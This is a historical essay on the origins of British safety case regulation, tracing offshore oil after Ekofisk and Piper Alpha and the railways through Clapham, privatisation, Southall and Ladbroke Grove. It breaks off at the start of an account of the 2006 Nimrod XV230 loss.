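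A blowout on Norway's Ekofisk Bravo platform in 1977 prompted a review by a committee under the safety specialist J. H. Burgoyne. The committee met 40 times in about a year and made 62 recommendations, according to Hansard (1980). Several concerned technical matters such as safety assessment during design and the fire protection of escape routes. Ministers accepted all but one of the 62, at least in principle.

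Everybody on the committee wanted a single agency to lead on offshore safety, but they disagreed about which. The majority chose the Petroleum Engineering Division. Two trade union officials, R. Lyons and J. Miller, dissented and chose HSE. They suspected that the division and the oil companies had grown too close, and wrote of "shared values and membership of closed groups".

Hamish Gray, the energy minister, defended the majority's choice in the Commons in November 1980. He said that safety inspectors needed constant access to the department's experts on reservoirs and geology, and that Britain had too few of them to split between two bodies. David Owen, for Labour, replied that the inspectors could take their knowledge with them, as the nuclear inspectors had when they moved to HSE. Owen also pointed to Norway, which had taken offshore safety away from its energy ministry at the end of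 1978. The majority had looked at Norway too, and had the impression that the Norwegians enforced their rules more rigidly and with less knowledge, at some expense to the operators.

Gray's side won. The division took full charge of offshore safety in February 1981, and HSE lent it four inspectors, according to Hansard (1981).

Ministers made this decision in 1980, after the Alexander Kielland, a floating hostel for oil workers, overturned in the Norwegian sector that March, killing 123 people, 24 of them British. They rejected a worked-out proposal for an independent regulator despite the recent disaster and pressure from the opposition to adopt it. The rig was Norwegian, which may have made it easier to refuse. The proposal also dealt only with who should regulate, and nobody was yet suggesting that platforms should need an accepted safety case.

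### Piper Alpha, 6 July 1988

Piper Alpha, operated by Occidental Petroleum, stood in the North Sea north-east of Aberdeen. It began producing oil in December 1976, less than four years after the field was discovered. According to *Loss Prevention Bulletin 261*, when Occidental asked to produce more, the government agreed on condition that the company also export the gas it had been burning off. The platform therefore had to process high-pressure gas as well as oil, and gas pipelines connected it to other installations.

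Processing the gas produced condensate, a light and very flammable liquid. Two pumps, A and B, could push it into the oil export pipeline. Normally one ran while the other was on standby.

On 6 July 1988 pump A was out of use. According to *Piper Alpha lessons for life cycle safety management* (Sylvester-Evans, 1990), it had a vibrating coupling that needed repair, and Occidental planned to do the pump's two-yearly maintenance at the same time. The day shift cut the pump's power. Workers also removed the safety valve that protected its discharge pipe from excess pressure and covered the openings with blind flanges, plates that close off the end of a pipe.

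Occidental controlled such jobs with permits to work. A permit authorises one job and should warn everyone else to leave the equipment alone until the work is done. AIChE's *Piper Alpha Case History* explains that the pump had one permit and its safety valve another. At the change of shift, nobody made sure the incoming crew knew about both.

During the evening pump B stopped and would not restart. Liquid was building up in the system and would soon have shut down the whole platform. The night shift knew that pump A was due for maintenance but thought the work had not begun, according to IChemE's *Piper Alpha Incident Summary*. Given that belief, using pump A was reasonable. They restored its power and started it. Condensate escaped where the valve should have been and exploded at about 10 p.m.

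The explosion knocked out the power and the control room. The fire pumps should have started automatically, but somebody had switched them to manual, and nobody got them started. An earlier safety audit had advised Occidental not to leave the pumps on manual during diving work.

Tartan and Claymore, two platforms that shared pipelines with Piper Alpha, kept pumping after the explosion and fed the fire. The heat then burst the gas pipelines one after another. Each held a large quantity of pressurised gas that nobody on Piper Alpha could still shut off. Flames rose about 200 metres, according to The Chemical Engineer's *Piper Alpha*.

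Many of the crew gathered in the living quarters to wait for instructions. The 1971 Act had given every installation a manager with powers like those of a ship's captain, but the inquiry judged that Piper Alpha's manager took "no initiative in an attempt to save life". According to AIChE, 81 people died in the quarters. Two vessels that could have helped were nearby, one of them equipped for firefighting, but neither did much to limit the disaster.

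Of the 226 people on board, 61 survived. The disaster killed 167 people, including two men from a rescue boat. Smoke killed 109 of them, far more than burns and other injuries did.

A worker had already died on the platform in 1987 after a failure of the same permit system. The Department of Energy investigated, and a court fined Occidental. According to Frank Dobson, Labour's energy spokesman, the company still did not change its arrangements.

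### How Cullen reached the safety case

A week after the disaster, the energy secretary appointed Lord Cullen to hold a public inquiry. His terms of reference covered both the cause of the disaster and what should be done to avoid similar accidents. After Flixborough, ministers had put those questions to two separate bodies. According to The National Archives' *Piper Alpha Public Inquiry*, Cullen sat for 180 days between November 1988 and February 1990. The government published his report on 12 November 1990.

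One possible conclusion was that the law was sound but the government had too few inspectors. Dobson told the Commons that the department had eight full-time field inspectors for 217 installations at the time of the disaster (Hansard, 1990). John Wakeham, by then energy secretary, replied that the number of inspectors had doubled to 60 since 1980, so the two men were probably counting different posts. Cullen agreed that there had been too few inspectors, but he also found their inspections "superficial to the point of being of little use as a test of safety".

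But Cullen thought that more visits of the same kind would not have been enough. In passages quoted by Oil and Gas Journal (1990), he doubted whether such inspections could ever show how well an operator managed safety. Piper Alpha burned because one shift failed to pass information to the next. An inspector checking valves and fire doors could find them all in order and easily miss a weakness like that, unless he also examined how the company ran its permits.

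Cullen found a similar fault in the prescriptive regulations, which dealt with equipment one item at a time, whereas the danger on Piper Alpha came from a combination of a pump without its valve, gas pipelines fed by other platforms, and living quarters that filled with smoke. Detailed rules also encouraged companies to aim for compliance instead of studying the hazards of their own platforms. Cullen concluded that the operator had to do that study, because no regulator could take responsibility for managing a platform from day to day.

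Cullen's first recommendation was therefore that every installation should have a safety case. The operator would use it to show that its management system was adequate, that it had identified and controlled the major hazards, and that the crew would have a temporary safe refuge and a way off in an emergency. The safety case would need the regulator's acceptance. The operator would also have to audit its own performance, and the regulator would review those audits. Cullen wanted goal-setting regulations to replace most of the rules made under the 1971 Act, though he expected some prescriptive rules to remain.

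The weak point of this scheme is that Occidental could have written a good account of its permit system even though people ignored it. Marjorie Mowlam, a Labour MP, made much the same objection on the day of publication. She said Occidental had already learned about the fire pumps from an audit, and asked how anyone would know that the new audits would work. Wakeham could only answer that the regulator would make sure that audits took place.

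A safety case would probably have helped more with the pipelines and the living quarters. These were permanent features of the platform, and anyone who had to show that the crew could survive a major fire would have had to ask how long the gas would burn and where the smoke would go.

Cullen also recommended moving offshore safety from the Department of Energy to HSE, as the two union officials had urged ten years earlier. Scott and Bunn (2018), in *Piper Alpha*, attribute this to a conflict of interest, because the department was also responsible for developing the oil industry. But Wakeham told MPs that Cullen had not based the recommendation on independence and had found no evidence that the department put production before safety. Wakeham had a department to defend, but anyone could check his account against the report, which was published that afternoon. He said the conclusion had changed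 since 1980 because the industry had grown more complex and HSE was much better placed to do the job. By 1990 HSE had been reading safety reports from chemical works for several years.

### Ideas that already existed

The government accepted all 106 recommendations on the day it published them. It could do so partly because most of the central ideas were familiar. Chemical works already wrote safety reports, and from 1981 Norway's regulator expected companies to evaluate a new platform's risks while designing it. Wakeham told MPs that the recommendations rested on "existing best practice in the industry", so some North Sea companies were presumably doing much of this already.

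The operators did not resist, either. In 1980 most oil companies had wanted safety to stay with the Department of Energy, but at Cullen's inquiry their trade association supported a single regulator and formal safety assessment. The head of Conoco's British company told Cullen that safety could not be legislated, and Cullen agreed. By December 1990 operators were hoping for a prompt transfer to HSE, according to Oil and Gas Journal's *U.K. Operators Assess Cullen Report's Fallout* (1990). This suited them, because new law was certain after 167 deaths and a company would rather write its own safety case than receive another eleven sets of detailed rules.

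The companies' support had limits. Woolfson argued in *Safety on North Sea oil platforms is being hampered by free market philosophy*, using industry documents, that they tried to limit the cost of the new controls and effectively vetoed successive sets of regulations in private negotiation. Woolfson was a committed critic of the industry, but the companies showed some of the same reluctance in the dispute over acceptance.

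When HSE consulted on its draft offshore regulations in 1992, critics objected that a formal decision on each safety case would go further than the rules for chemical works. Barrell, the head of HSE's new Offshore Safety Division, replied in *Control of Major Hazards Offshore* that an onshore report only had to give certain information, while an offshore case had to demonstrate that the arrangements were adequate. Barrell argued that demanding a demonstration and then not saying whether it had succeeded would be inconsistent. Offshore workers also needed the extra assurance, Barrell added, because they could not simply walk away from a fire.

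Acceptance was required offshore mainly because Cullen had explicitly recommended it and ministers had promised to carry out all his recommendations. Neither of the other arguments is conclusive. The 1984 regulations could also have required a demonstration, as COMAH later did without requiring acceptance. Isolation is a better reason, but a chemical works can kill people who live nearby and have not chosen to work there.

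### The regulations of 1992

HSE took over in April 1991 with about 100 staff. A year later it had 226, including 108 inspectors, and aimed for about 400 by 1994. The government promised to raise the offshore safety budget from £13 million in 1990/91 to £35 million in 1994/95.

The Offshore Safety Act 1992 brought the old offshore laws under the 1974 Act, so that ministers could replace them with goal-setting regulations. Another Act passed the same month protected safety representatives from dismissal for doing their job. Ministers then made the Offshore Installations (Safety Case) Regulations in November 1992.

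Under these regulations, each safety case had to show four things:

- The management system was good enough to ensure that the operator obeyed safety law.
- The operator had adequate arrangements for auditing that system and reporting on it.
- The operator had identified every hazard that could cause a major accident.
- It had evaluated the risks and had reduced them, or would reduce them, to the lowest level reasonably practicable.

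The last of these is the ALARP test. The regulations applied to mobile drilling rigs as well as fixed platforms. An operator had to revise its safety case whenever necessary, get HSE's agreement to any material change, and resubmit the whole case every three years. It also had to follow the procedures described in the case, so if Occidental had set out its permit system in a safety case, it would have broken the law by ignoring that system.

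The regulations took effect on 31 May 1993, and operators of existing installations had until 30 November that year to submit their safety cases. After 30 November 1995, no installation could operate without an accepted one. HSE counted 216 cases for existing installations and said all arrived by the deadline. Oil and Gas Journal's *U.K. Pressing Campaign to Improve Offshore Safety* reported 215 and said one from Norway arrived a day late.

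HSE raised its concerns in "issue notes". By the end of March 1995 it had sent 13 about problems that had to be solved before it would accept a safety case, and 575 about problems that might prevent acceptance. Some led to real changes. One operator replaced the six inner mooring lines of a floating platform. Another failed to show that a drilling rig's risks were tolerable, then withdrew its safety case and took the rig off the British market. In a small sample, though, only about 10% of notes led to a tangible safety improvement. The rest ended with a clarification or more information.

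By then HSE had accepted 89 cases and refused none, which left more than a hundred to decide in eight months. Refusal would have stopped production, so the deadline put pressure on the regulator as well as the companies. HSE told critics that operators had already improved their platforms because they knew experts would read their cases, which is plausible but hard to measure. The operators completed the process in November 1995, according to Baily's *Offshore Northern Europe U.K. Offshore Safety Regime Raises New Challenges* (1996).

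### HSE's evaluation

Shortly before the deadline, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) published *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1995), which combined five studies of the new regime. HSE did two itself, using its own records of safety cases. Aberdeen University did the other three, which covered managers' opinions, workers' opinions and costs.

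HSE examined 13 installations, with about 8% of the offshore workforce, whose safety cases gave the risk before and after planned improvements. Across the 13, it expected deaths to fall by 70%, from 4 a year to 1.19. On one steel platform dating from 1978, a worker's annual chance of being killed was expected to fall from about 1 in 260 to about 1 in 1,200.

These were forecasts calculated by the operators and their contractors. HSE had picked the 13 because they had usable figures, and it did not test whether they were typical. Three old platforms accounted for 82% of the improvement, and their owners were rebuilding them partly for commercial reasons. HSE said the regulations were unlikely to be the only cause. It did not check the forecasts against accident records, and it had no comparison group of platforms without safety cases.

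The cost estimates are more reliable, since they came mostly from company accounts. The researchers got figures from 19 companies and scaled them up to the whole industry. They estimated that the regulations cost between £1.2 billion and £1.4 billion up to the end of 1995, near the bottom of the range that HSE had forecast. All spending prompted by Piper Alpha came to between £2.3 billion and £2.6 billion. The companies could quantify less than £20 million of financial benefits, although all of them said there were large benefits they could not quantify. HSE had expected between £2.6 billion and £4.6 billion of benefits by 2006, mostly from fewer ordinary accidents, and had warned that they would come slowly.

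The researchers also interviewed 78 managers, including some from contractors. Most liked the regime, but many complained about paperwork, and managers of drilling companies thought the rules were designed for production platforms. Of the 21 operators and rig owners surveyed, nine said the regulations had directly influenced how they managed safety. Ten of the other twelve mainly credited Cullen's report. Companies had expected the regime for two years before it became law, which fits these answers and makes the separate effect of the regulations almost impossible to isolate. Three smaller companies were too busy to take part, so the survey probably understates the burden on firms of that size.

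Of 1,102 workers who filled in a questionnaire, mostly while waiting for helicopters, 72% felt more confident that somebody was managing the risks because each installation would need an accepted safety case. But more than a fifth thought HSE wrote the safety cases, which was a serious misunderstanding because the regime was meant to make operators think through the risks themselves.

Together, the studies give good evidence that companies spent a great deal of money and gave more attention to safety, but only weak evidence that safety cases themselves saved lives.

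### The disaster, the inquiry and the proposal

Barrell wrote in 1992 that it often takes a major accident to make governments review their controls, and the North Sea record largely supports this. Gray had rejected an independent regulator in 1980. Dobson said that almost nothing came of Burgoyne's main recommendations in the eight years that followed, and nothing suggests that ministers were preparing offshore safety cases in June 1988. Margaret Thatcher was prime minister both when the government refused to move safety to HSE and when it agreed to. The disaster therefore ended a deadlock rather than just speeding up a reform already on its way.

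However, the law that came most directly from the disaster was prescriptive. In 1989, while Cullen was still hearing evidence, the Department of Energy made regulations requiring emergency shutdown valves on pipelines. These dealt with the cause of the worst fires and took effect quickly, with the 19 surveyed companies spending £465 million on such valves by the end of 1992. Without an inquiry, ministers might well have stopped at a few more rules of this kind, much as Parliament had responded to the Sea Gem disaster with a detailed code.

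The new regime could follow quickly once Cullen had reported because of the earlier proposals. Safety reports became law on land ten and a half years after Flixborough, whereas the offshore regulations came four years and four months after Piper Alpha, and the inquiry took more than half of that time. HSE had a working model to adapt, staff who had used it, and an industry that had accepted the main idea.

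Cullen's own contribution is clearest in the requirement that the regulator accept each safety case. After Flixborough, the experts had advised against licensing, and chemical works were only required to report. Wakeham defended the government's record by pointing out that it had followed the advice it received both times, from Burgoyne's majority in 1980 and from Cullen in 1990. If Cullen had recommended copying the onshore rules unchanged, ministers would probably have agreed to that too.

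## The railways, 1988 to 2006: Clapham, privatisation and Ladbroke Grove

The dates suggest that privatisation led to the rail safety case, and papers from the time support this. The first Railways (Safety Case) Regulations took effect at the end of February 1994, a month before the government split up British Rail, the state company that ran almost the whole network, to privatise it. The usual account is that fatal crashes led to the regulations, as happened in the North Sea. But the Clapham crash, which killed 35 people, happened in December 1988, five months after Piper Alpha and five years before the regulations. Ladbroke Grove, which killed 31, happened in October 1999, more than five years after them.

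### The loose wire at Clapham

In 1988 British Rail was replacing the signals, most of them from about 1936, on the lines into Waterloo. The new signals, like the old ones, detected trains using an electric current in the rails. While a stretch of track is empty, the current holds a relay, an electrical switch, closed. When a train arrives, its wheels short out the current, the relay opens and the signal behind the train turns red. A broken wire or a power cut should also turn the signal red, so most faults stop trains. A stray wire that carries current around the open relay is much more dangerous, because the signal then does not turn red when a train arrives.

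On Sunday 27 November a technician rewired the relay room at Clapham Junction for one of the new signals. This made an old wire redundant, and he should have disconnected it at both ends. The public inquiry's report, *Investigation into the Clapham Junction Railway Accident* (Hidden, 1989), found that he left one end attached to a fuse. He took the other end off the relay but only pushed it aside, without cutting it back, taping it or tying it out of the way. Leaving the wire on the fuse was out of character, and Hidden attributed it to an interruption. But the technician did not normally cut wires back, nor did many of his colleagues, and in sixteen years nobody had told him this was wrong.

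The wire did no harm for two weeks. On Sunday 11 December the same technician replaced the relay next to it, and the bare end moved back against its old terminal. The next morning, at about 8.10, a train from Basingstoke was standing beyond the signal, which failed to turn red. A crowded train from Poole passed the signal, came round a bend and ran into the back of the stationary train, then struck an empty train coming the other way. All 35 people who died had been in the first two coaches of the Poole train. Another 484 people were injured.

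A wire count would have caught the mistake. In this check, someone other than the installer compares the number of wires on each terminal with the number on the diagram. The fuse had two wires, but the diagram showed one. A British Rail departmental instruction issued in May 1987 required a wire count on all such work, but the supervisor had never received a copy, and he spent that Sunday working outdoors with a track gang. The engineer in charge of testing was filling in for six weeks in a job he had not wanted, and he saw the instruction as something that had turned up in his in-tray. He still signed a certificate, drafted by a colleague who had never read the instruction, stating that the work had been tested in accordance with it.

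The men were also working too many days. A junior engineer had planned the weekend work in 1986 and early 1987, by hand on a few sheets of paper, and had assumed staff numbers would stay the same. Staff numbers fell, but nobody revised the plan, and British Rail filled the gaps with volunteers on overtime. In the thirteen weeks before the accident, 28% of the workforce worked every day and another 34% had one day off a fortnight. Overtime could double the technician's basic pay of £8,000 a year. He told the inquiry that he was not tired, and Hidden rejected the suggestion that the men were exhausted. But Hidden concluded that working without days off had probably blunted the technician's concentration.

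Managers had received a warning in November 1985, when there were several wiring failures at Oxted, in Surrey. A wire count could have found one of them. None caused an accident, so British Rail did not have to tell the Railway Inspectorate, the government's rail safety inspectors. The regional signal engineer correctly identified poor testing as the problem. He ordered a new testing instruction, set up a specialist team and told it to train more testers. The instruction took eighteen months to appear, and the team trained no testers before British Rail disbanded it.

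### Hidden's 93 recommendations

The barrister Anthony Hidden heard 122 witnesses over 56 days, and the government published his report in November 1989. The transport secretary told the Commons that the report had revealed "major defects" in how the region organised, supervised and tested its signalling work (Hansard, 1989).

Many of the 93 recommendations were specific. British Rail was to cut back and insulate redundant wires, carry out independent wire counts, train and certify its testers, and keep them independent of the people whose work they tested. It was to stop excessive overtime and put one person in charge of each signalling scheme. It was to tell the Inspectorate about dangerous signal failures even when no accident followed, so that knowledge of a failure like the one at Oxted would not stay within one department. Hidden also wanted radios in drivers' cabs and stronger coaches.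 Twenty recommendations dealt with the emergency services.

None of the 93 recommendations was for a safety case. The closest were those on quality management and independent safety audits. The idea already existed, since operators of chemical works had been writing safety reports for several years. A year later, Lord Cullen made the safety case his first recommendation after Piper Alpha. The problem there was rather similar, in that people on the job had ignored a sound procedure.

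Hidden may have seen no need for a safety case regime because the railway had a single operator. Many of his recommendations begin "BR shall", and British Rail was a public body whose board answered to a minister. The North Sea had many companies and more than two hundred installations, so Cullen needed a legal duty that would apply to each of them.

Hidden did ask for changes to a different kind of approval regime. Under an Act of 1933, which largely repeated one of 1871, certain new railway works needed the minister's approval before they came into use. The rules were so unclear that British Rail had notified the Inspectorate of only two parts of the Waterloo scheme. Hidden suspected that if the whole scheme had needed approval, somebody more senior would have had to prepare the weekend programme, which was left in a junior engineer's handwriting. He wanted the government to clarify which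 works needed approval and to extend the law to trains. Parliament replaced the old provision in 1992, and regulations in 1994 extended the approval requirement to trains. If Clapham led to any approval law, it was this revision of a rule that dated from 1871.

Hidden wrote that a month before the crash, an outsider looking at the signalling department's written instructions might well have thought that everything was in order. The instructions covered how to secure old wires and how to test new ones. This matters for safety cases because an official reading one is also an outsider looking at documents. British Rail could have sincerely described its wire counts in a safety case and attached the test certificates as evidence, even though nobody was counting the wires. Somebody would have had to visit a relay room on a Sunday to find that out.

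By November 1992 ministers could say that British Rail had carried out all the recommendations addressed to it or had them in hand (Hansard, 1992). Those in hand included an automatic braking system that most of the network never got. But signalling work did change. In a statement on RAIB's *Report 19/2018* (2018), Simon French, the chief inspector of rail accidents, called Clapham a turning point and said the recommendations had fundamentally changed several aspects of how the railway is run. The report was about a collision at Waterloo in August 2017, also during signalling work, and the similarities made RAIB worry that the industry was forgetting what it had learned from Clapham.

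Clapham may have indirectly helped bring about rail safety cases. Historians at the University of Reading place it in a run of disasters between 1987 and 1989 that made regulators take public opinion much more seriously. One of their interviewees remembered a senior HSE figure calling worker safety a "dead volcano" and public safety the live one. In December 1990 the Railway Inspectorate moved from the Department of Transport to HSE. If Clapham and the King's Cross underground fire of 1987 contributed to that move, they helped put the railways under a regulator already used to reading safety reports. But HSE ran the Inspectorate for more than three years before any railway needed a safety case, and it was privatisation that prompted the requirement.

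### Safety cases for a divided railway

When the government published its plans for privatisation in July 1992, British Rail owned the track, ran the trains and wrote the rules. If its signal engineers and train managers disagreed, somebody above them could settle the matter. The government planned to give the track and signals to a new company, Railtrack, and let private firms bid to run the passenger trains. Other companies would own the trains and maintain the track. A driver employed by one company would then rely on signals owned by a second and repaired by a third.

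This meant that somebody had to decide whether a new company was competent to run trains and whether its procedures would fit with everyone else's, a problem British Rail had never had to solve. Ministers asked the Health and Safety Commission how to keep the railway safe under the new arrangements. The Commission published its reply, *Ensuring Safety on Britain's Railways*, in January 1993, as Parliament was beginning work on the privatisation Bill. It proposed that each company be responsible for the risks under its control and set out in a safety case how it would manage them. The government agreed, and the regulations followed about a year later.

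The Commission proposed a chain of acceptance, often called the "cascade". Railtrack wrote a safety case for the track and signals and sent it to HSE. Each train operator wrote one for its trains and staff and sent it to Railtrack. Companies that ran stations also sent their safety cases to Railtrack. A train operator could not run trains until Railtrack had accepted its case. HSE supervised the arrangement but formally decided only on Railtrack's case.

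This arrangement made some sense. Railtrack would have to fit every operator's trains into one timetable and one set of signals, so it was well placed to see where one company's plans might endanger another. It could also refuse access to its track. The arrangement kept responsibility inside the industry, as the experts on chemical works had wanted when they advised against licensing in 1979.

But Railtrack depended on the fees that train operators paid to use its track, so refusing a safety case meant turning away a customer. It also had an interest in where the blame for a risk lay. If drivers kept passing a certain signal at red, the fault might be in the operator's training or in Railtrack's signal, and Railtrack was the one judging the training. Offshore, a public regulator decided whether to accept a safety case, but train operators needed approval from a company, which the government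 sold on the stock market in 1996.

*The UK Rail Industry 1993-2000* (Smith, 2002), a doctoral thesis on risk management before and after privatisation, describes how little the public took part in bringing safety cases to the railways. People argued about fares and services, while industry experts adapted the safety case from the nuclear and oil industries. The offshore regulations were only fifteen months old when the rail regulations took effect.

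Of the British safety case regimes, the railway's is the clearest example so far of one that did not need a disaster. Clapham was recent enough to count under a ten-year limit, and memories of it may be one reason ministers wanted the Commission's advice. But its inquiry had not asked for safety cases, and the regulations were written to deal with a question about dividing the railway that would have come up without the crash. Piper Alpha surely made the idea of a safety case more familiar, and someone who thinks disasters are necessary could argue that it led indirectly to the rail regime. However, HSE could have taken the same idea from nuclear plants or chemical works, and borrowing a rule from another industry is what a government does when it has not waited for a disaster in the industry it is regulating.

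### Southall, 19 September 1997

The first major test of the new arrangements was a crash on the main line from Paddington to the west. A Great Western express from Swansea passed a red signal at Southall, in west London, and hit a freight train crossing its path, killing seven people.

The express had two devices that might have prevented this. One, the Automatic Warning System (AWS), sounds a bell in the cab when the next signal is green and a horn when it is yellow or red. If the driver does not respond to the horn, the brakes come on. AWS was not working on this train. The other, Automatic Train Protection (ATP), calculates whether a train is going too fast to stop at a red signal and brakes if the driver does not. Great Western was trying out ATP and had it switched off on this train. Railtrack had accepted Great Western's safety case, and the industry's rules did not prevent the company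 from running a high-speed train with neither device in use.

The government appointed John Uff, a barrister and engineer, to hold a public inquiry, but the criminal case had to come first. A court fined Great Western £1.5 million in July 1999. Uff began hearing evidence that September, two years after the crash. About two weeks later, another crash happened a few miles up the line.

### Ladbroke Grove, 5 October 1999

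At 8.06 that morning a three-coach Thames Trains service left Paddington for Bedwyn. About two miles out it passed a red signal, SN109, and ran through a set of points onto the line used by trains coming into London. There it collided almost head-on with a Great Western express from Cheltenham, at a combined speed of about 130 mph, and diesel from the trains caught fire. Both drivers and 29 other people died, and more than 400 were injured.

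Drivers had passed SN109 at red eight times in the previous six years. It stood with several other signals on a gantry over the tracks, in an area that British Rail and then Railtrack had rebuilt in the 1990s. A bridge and the equipment for the overhead electric wires blocked the view of it until a train was fairly close, and its red light came into view later than those of the neighbouring signals. Its lights were also arranged unusually, with the red one off to the side. On 5 October, low sun behind the train was shining onto the signal. The driver could not be asked what he had seen, but the inquiry thought the poor view and the sunlight together had probably made him believe that he could proceed.

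AWS was working on the Thames train, but it could not alert the driver to his mistake because it sounds the same horn for yellow and red signals. The driver cancels the warning by pressing a button, and may do so several times in a couple of minutes when leaving a busy station.

Lord Cullen, who had led the Piper Alpha inquiry, also led this one. He found that Railtrack had repeatedly failed to convene the committee that should have checked whether drivers could see the signals on the gantry. A Great Western director had written to Railtrack in 1998 to ask what it was doing about SN109. Thames Trains had trained its driver badly. The driver had qualified about two weeks before the crash, and nobody had told him that other drivers kept passing SN109 at red. His instructor did not think teaching him the route out of Paddington was part of the job.

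Railtrack therefore knew about the signal, and Thames Trains knew how inexperienced its driver was. A safety case for the whole railway might have brought those facts together. The cascade was supposed to do this by having Railtrack read the operators' cases, but Railtrack could not have learned from a general account of driver training that a new driver was about to meet SN109 in bright sunlight.

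### Why the train had no automatic protection

ATP would have stopped the Thames train, and Hidden had called for it ten years earlier. When he wrote, drivers were passing red signals about 800 times a year, and this worried the Inspectorate more than anything else. He wanted ATP working within five years of British Rail choosing a system. He recommended it to prevent a different kind of accident from Clapham, where the driver had obeyed his signals and ATP would not have helped.

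British Rail tested automatic train protection (ATP) on two routes, but in 1994 it and Railtrack concluded that fitting it everywhere would cost too much. They estimated the cost at about £14 million for each death prevented, several times what the industry normally thought worth spending. Ministers accepted their conclusion in 1995. In 1998 consultants advised Thames Trains that fitting ATP to its trains would not be worth the cost, even though the line out of Paddington was one of the two test routes.

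This was an application of the "reasonably practicable" test, and a company could reasonably argue that ATP had failed it, though the strength of the argument depended on the estimates. Smith found that experts for the various parties at the Ladbroke Grove inquiries used the same methods and came to radically different conclusions. A few rare accidents account for most of the deaths that ATP would prevent, so one accident more or fewer in the record changes the estimate greatly.

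Instead of ATP, the industry developed the much cheaper Train Protection and Warning System (TPWS). It brakes a train that passes a red signal or approaches one too fast, but it works only at chosen places and does not supervise the driver along the whole line. The Railway Safety Regulations 1999 required train protection across the network by the start of 2004, which in practice meant TPWS on most lines. They also set a date for withdrawing the old type of coach that broke up so badly at Clapham.

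Ministers made these regulations in August 1999, two months before Ladbroke Grove, although people sometimes list them among its results. Southall may have added some urgency. TPWS came out of the search for a cheaper system after the industry gave up on ATP. When the trains collided at Ladbroke Grove, the right law existed, but TPWS had not yet been fitted at SN109, where it would very probably have prevented the crash.

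### From Railtrack to HSE, 1999 to 2001

Within days of the crash, John Prescott, the deputy prime minister, indicated that Railtrack would lose its main safety functions. The Railways (Safety Case) Regulations 2000 made this change from 31 December 2000. Train and station operators now had to send their safety cases to HSE, as Railtrack already did, so every company on the main network needed a public regulator to accept its case.

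The change took less than fifteen months. The offshore regime took more than four years, but the government had to create that regime, whereas on the railways it only had to change who made the decision. HSE had been accepting cases from Railtrack since 1994 and from oil companies since 1993. The objection to Railtrack's role had been obvious from the start, and the crash gave ministers a new reason to act on it.

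Ministers made this change before the inquiry had reported. Cullen and Uff published a joint report on train protection in March 2001. Cullen's report on the crash itself followed in June, and his report on managing and regulating rail safety in September, when the 2000 regulations had been in force for almost nine months. Cullen's recommendation had decided the law after Piper Alpha, but this time he was reviewing a law that had already changed. He supported keeping safety cases and improving them.

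Ministers were right to remove the conflict of interest, but the change probably would not have prevented Ladbroke Grove. The signal belonged to Railtrack, which had always submitted its own safety case to HSE, and HSE had also missed the problem with the signal. Cullen criticised the Railway Inspectorate, by then part of HSE, for trusting companies too much and not pressing them hard enough. The inspectorate was short of staff, and it had been slow to deal with the approval of the new signals at Paddington under the procedure that Hidden had wanted to strengthen.

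Smith's thesis goes further and argues that the rail safety case regime had failed. Smith draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow, who held that serious accidents are inevitable in systems whose parts interact in complicated ways and leave little slack when something goes wrong. Smith argues that privatisation made the railway such a system by replacing one organisation with many companies linked by contracts, and that safety cases could not make up for this fragmentation, partly because many subcontractors fell outside them. Smith also thinks the regulators relied too heavily on Railtrack, calls Cullen's wish to extend the regime "ill advised", and suggests heavier fines and prosecutions for corporate killing instead.

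The division of knowledge about SN109 fits this argument well, but Clapham does not. In 1988 British Rail ran both the track and the trains, with no contracts between them, and it too had failed to pass on warnings or to check that people followed its rules. Breaking up the railway may have made such failures more likely, but they happened before it. Southall and Ladbroke Grove show that a company could hold an accepted safety case and still run trains in a way that almost anyone who knew the facts would have called dangerous. The two crashes do not show that safety cases made no difference, since nobody knows how many crashes there would have been without them.

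### The Rail Accident Investigation Branch

Cullen's September report also recommended an independent body to investigate rail accidents, as Britain already had for aircraft and ships. The Railway Inspectorate had been doing this work, so an inspector looking into a crash might have to ask whether other inspectors should have prevented it. It could also prosecute, which gave witnesses a good reason to say as little as possible. After the Southall crash, the public had waited a long time for an explanation while a prosecution went ahead.

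Parliament created the Rail Accident Investigation Branch (RAIB) in the Railways and Transport Safety Act 2003, and the branch began work in October 2005. It looks for causes and makes recommendations, but does not prosecute or decide who is liable. It also investigates near misses, the kind of event British Rail could keep to itself after Oxted.

This change can fairly be traced from the crash through the inquiry to the statute, but European law was moving in the same direction. RAIB's *Two incidents involving track workers between Clapham Junction and Earlsfield* (2012) cites a 2004 European directive on railway safety, alongside the British Act and regulations, as legal authority for its investigation. The directive required every member state to have an independent investigating body, so Britain would have needed one by about 2006 in any case. Ladbroke Grove seems to have brought it forward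 slightly and perhaps made it stronger.

### Certificates in place of safety cases, 2006

The same directive ended the rail safety case. The European Union wanted train companies to be able to compete across borders, but each member state had its own way of deciding which companies were safe enough to run trains. A company approved in France might have to start again in Britain with an entirely different kind of document. The directive set up a common system, which Britain adopted in the Railways and Other Guided Transport Systems (Safety) Regulations 2006.

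Under these regulations a train operator on the main line needs a safety certificate, and the company that manages the track needs a safety authorisation. By 2006 that company was Network Rail, which had taken over from Railtrack in 2002. The Office of Rail Regulation issued both documents. It had been mainly an economic regulator until it took over rail safety from HSE in April 2006.

To get a certificate, an operator has to show that it has a safety management system with certain elements, such as procedures for assessing risks, training staff and learning from accidents. A safety case also had to argue that the operation itself was safe enough. The 1974 Act and the new regulations still require the operator to assess its risks and reduce them as far as is reasonably practicable, but it no longer has to get a regulator to accept the whole argument. Main-line railways therefore still have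 an approval regime, but it is no longer a safety case regime in the strict sense.

In the meantime, a broken rail had caused a crash at Hatfield that killed four people in October 2000, and faulty points had caused another at Potters Bar that killed seven in May 2002. The new system came from the effort to open up the European rail market, not from these crashes. It replaced the rail safety case, which had been brought in twelve years earlier as part of a reorganisation of the industry.

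## Later disasters, 2006 to 2026: Nimrod, Deepwater Horizon and Grenfell Tower

In 2006, the year main-line railways gave up safety cases, an RAF Nimrod caught fire in the air, killing everyone on board. The Nimrod had a safety case covering that one type of aircraft, whereas train companies had written theirs about their operations in general. The Nimrod safety case listed the hazard that destroyed the aircraft.

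### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006 the reconnaissance aircraft Nimrod XV230 had just refuelled from a tanker over Helmand, Afghanistan. Fuel got into a bay low in the fuselage, beside a duct at about 400 degrees, and caught fire. The bay had no automatic extinguisher and the crew could not reach it. All 14 people on board died.

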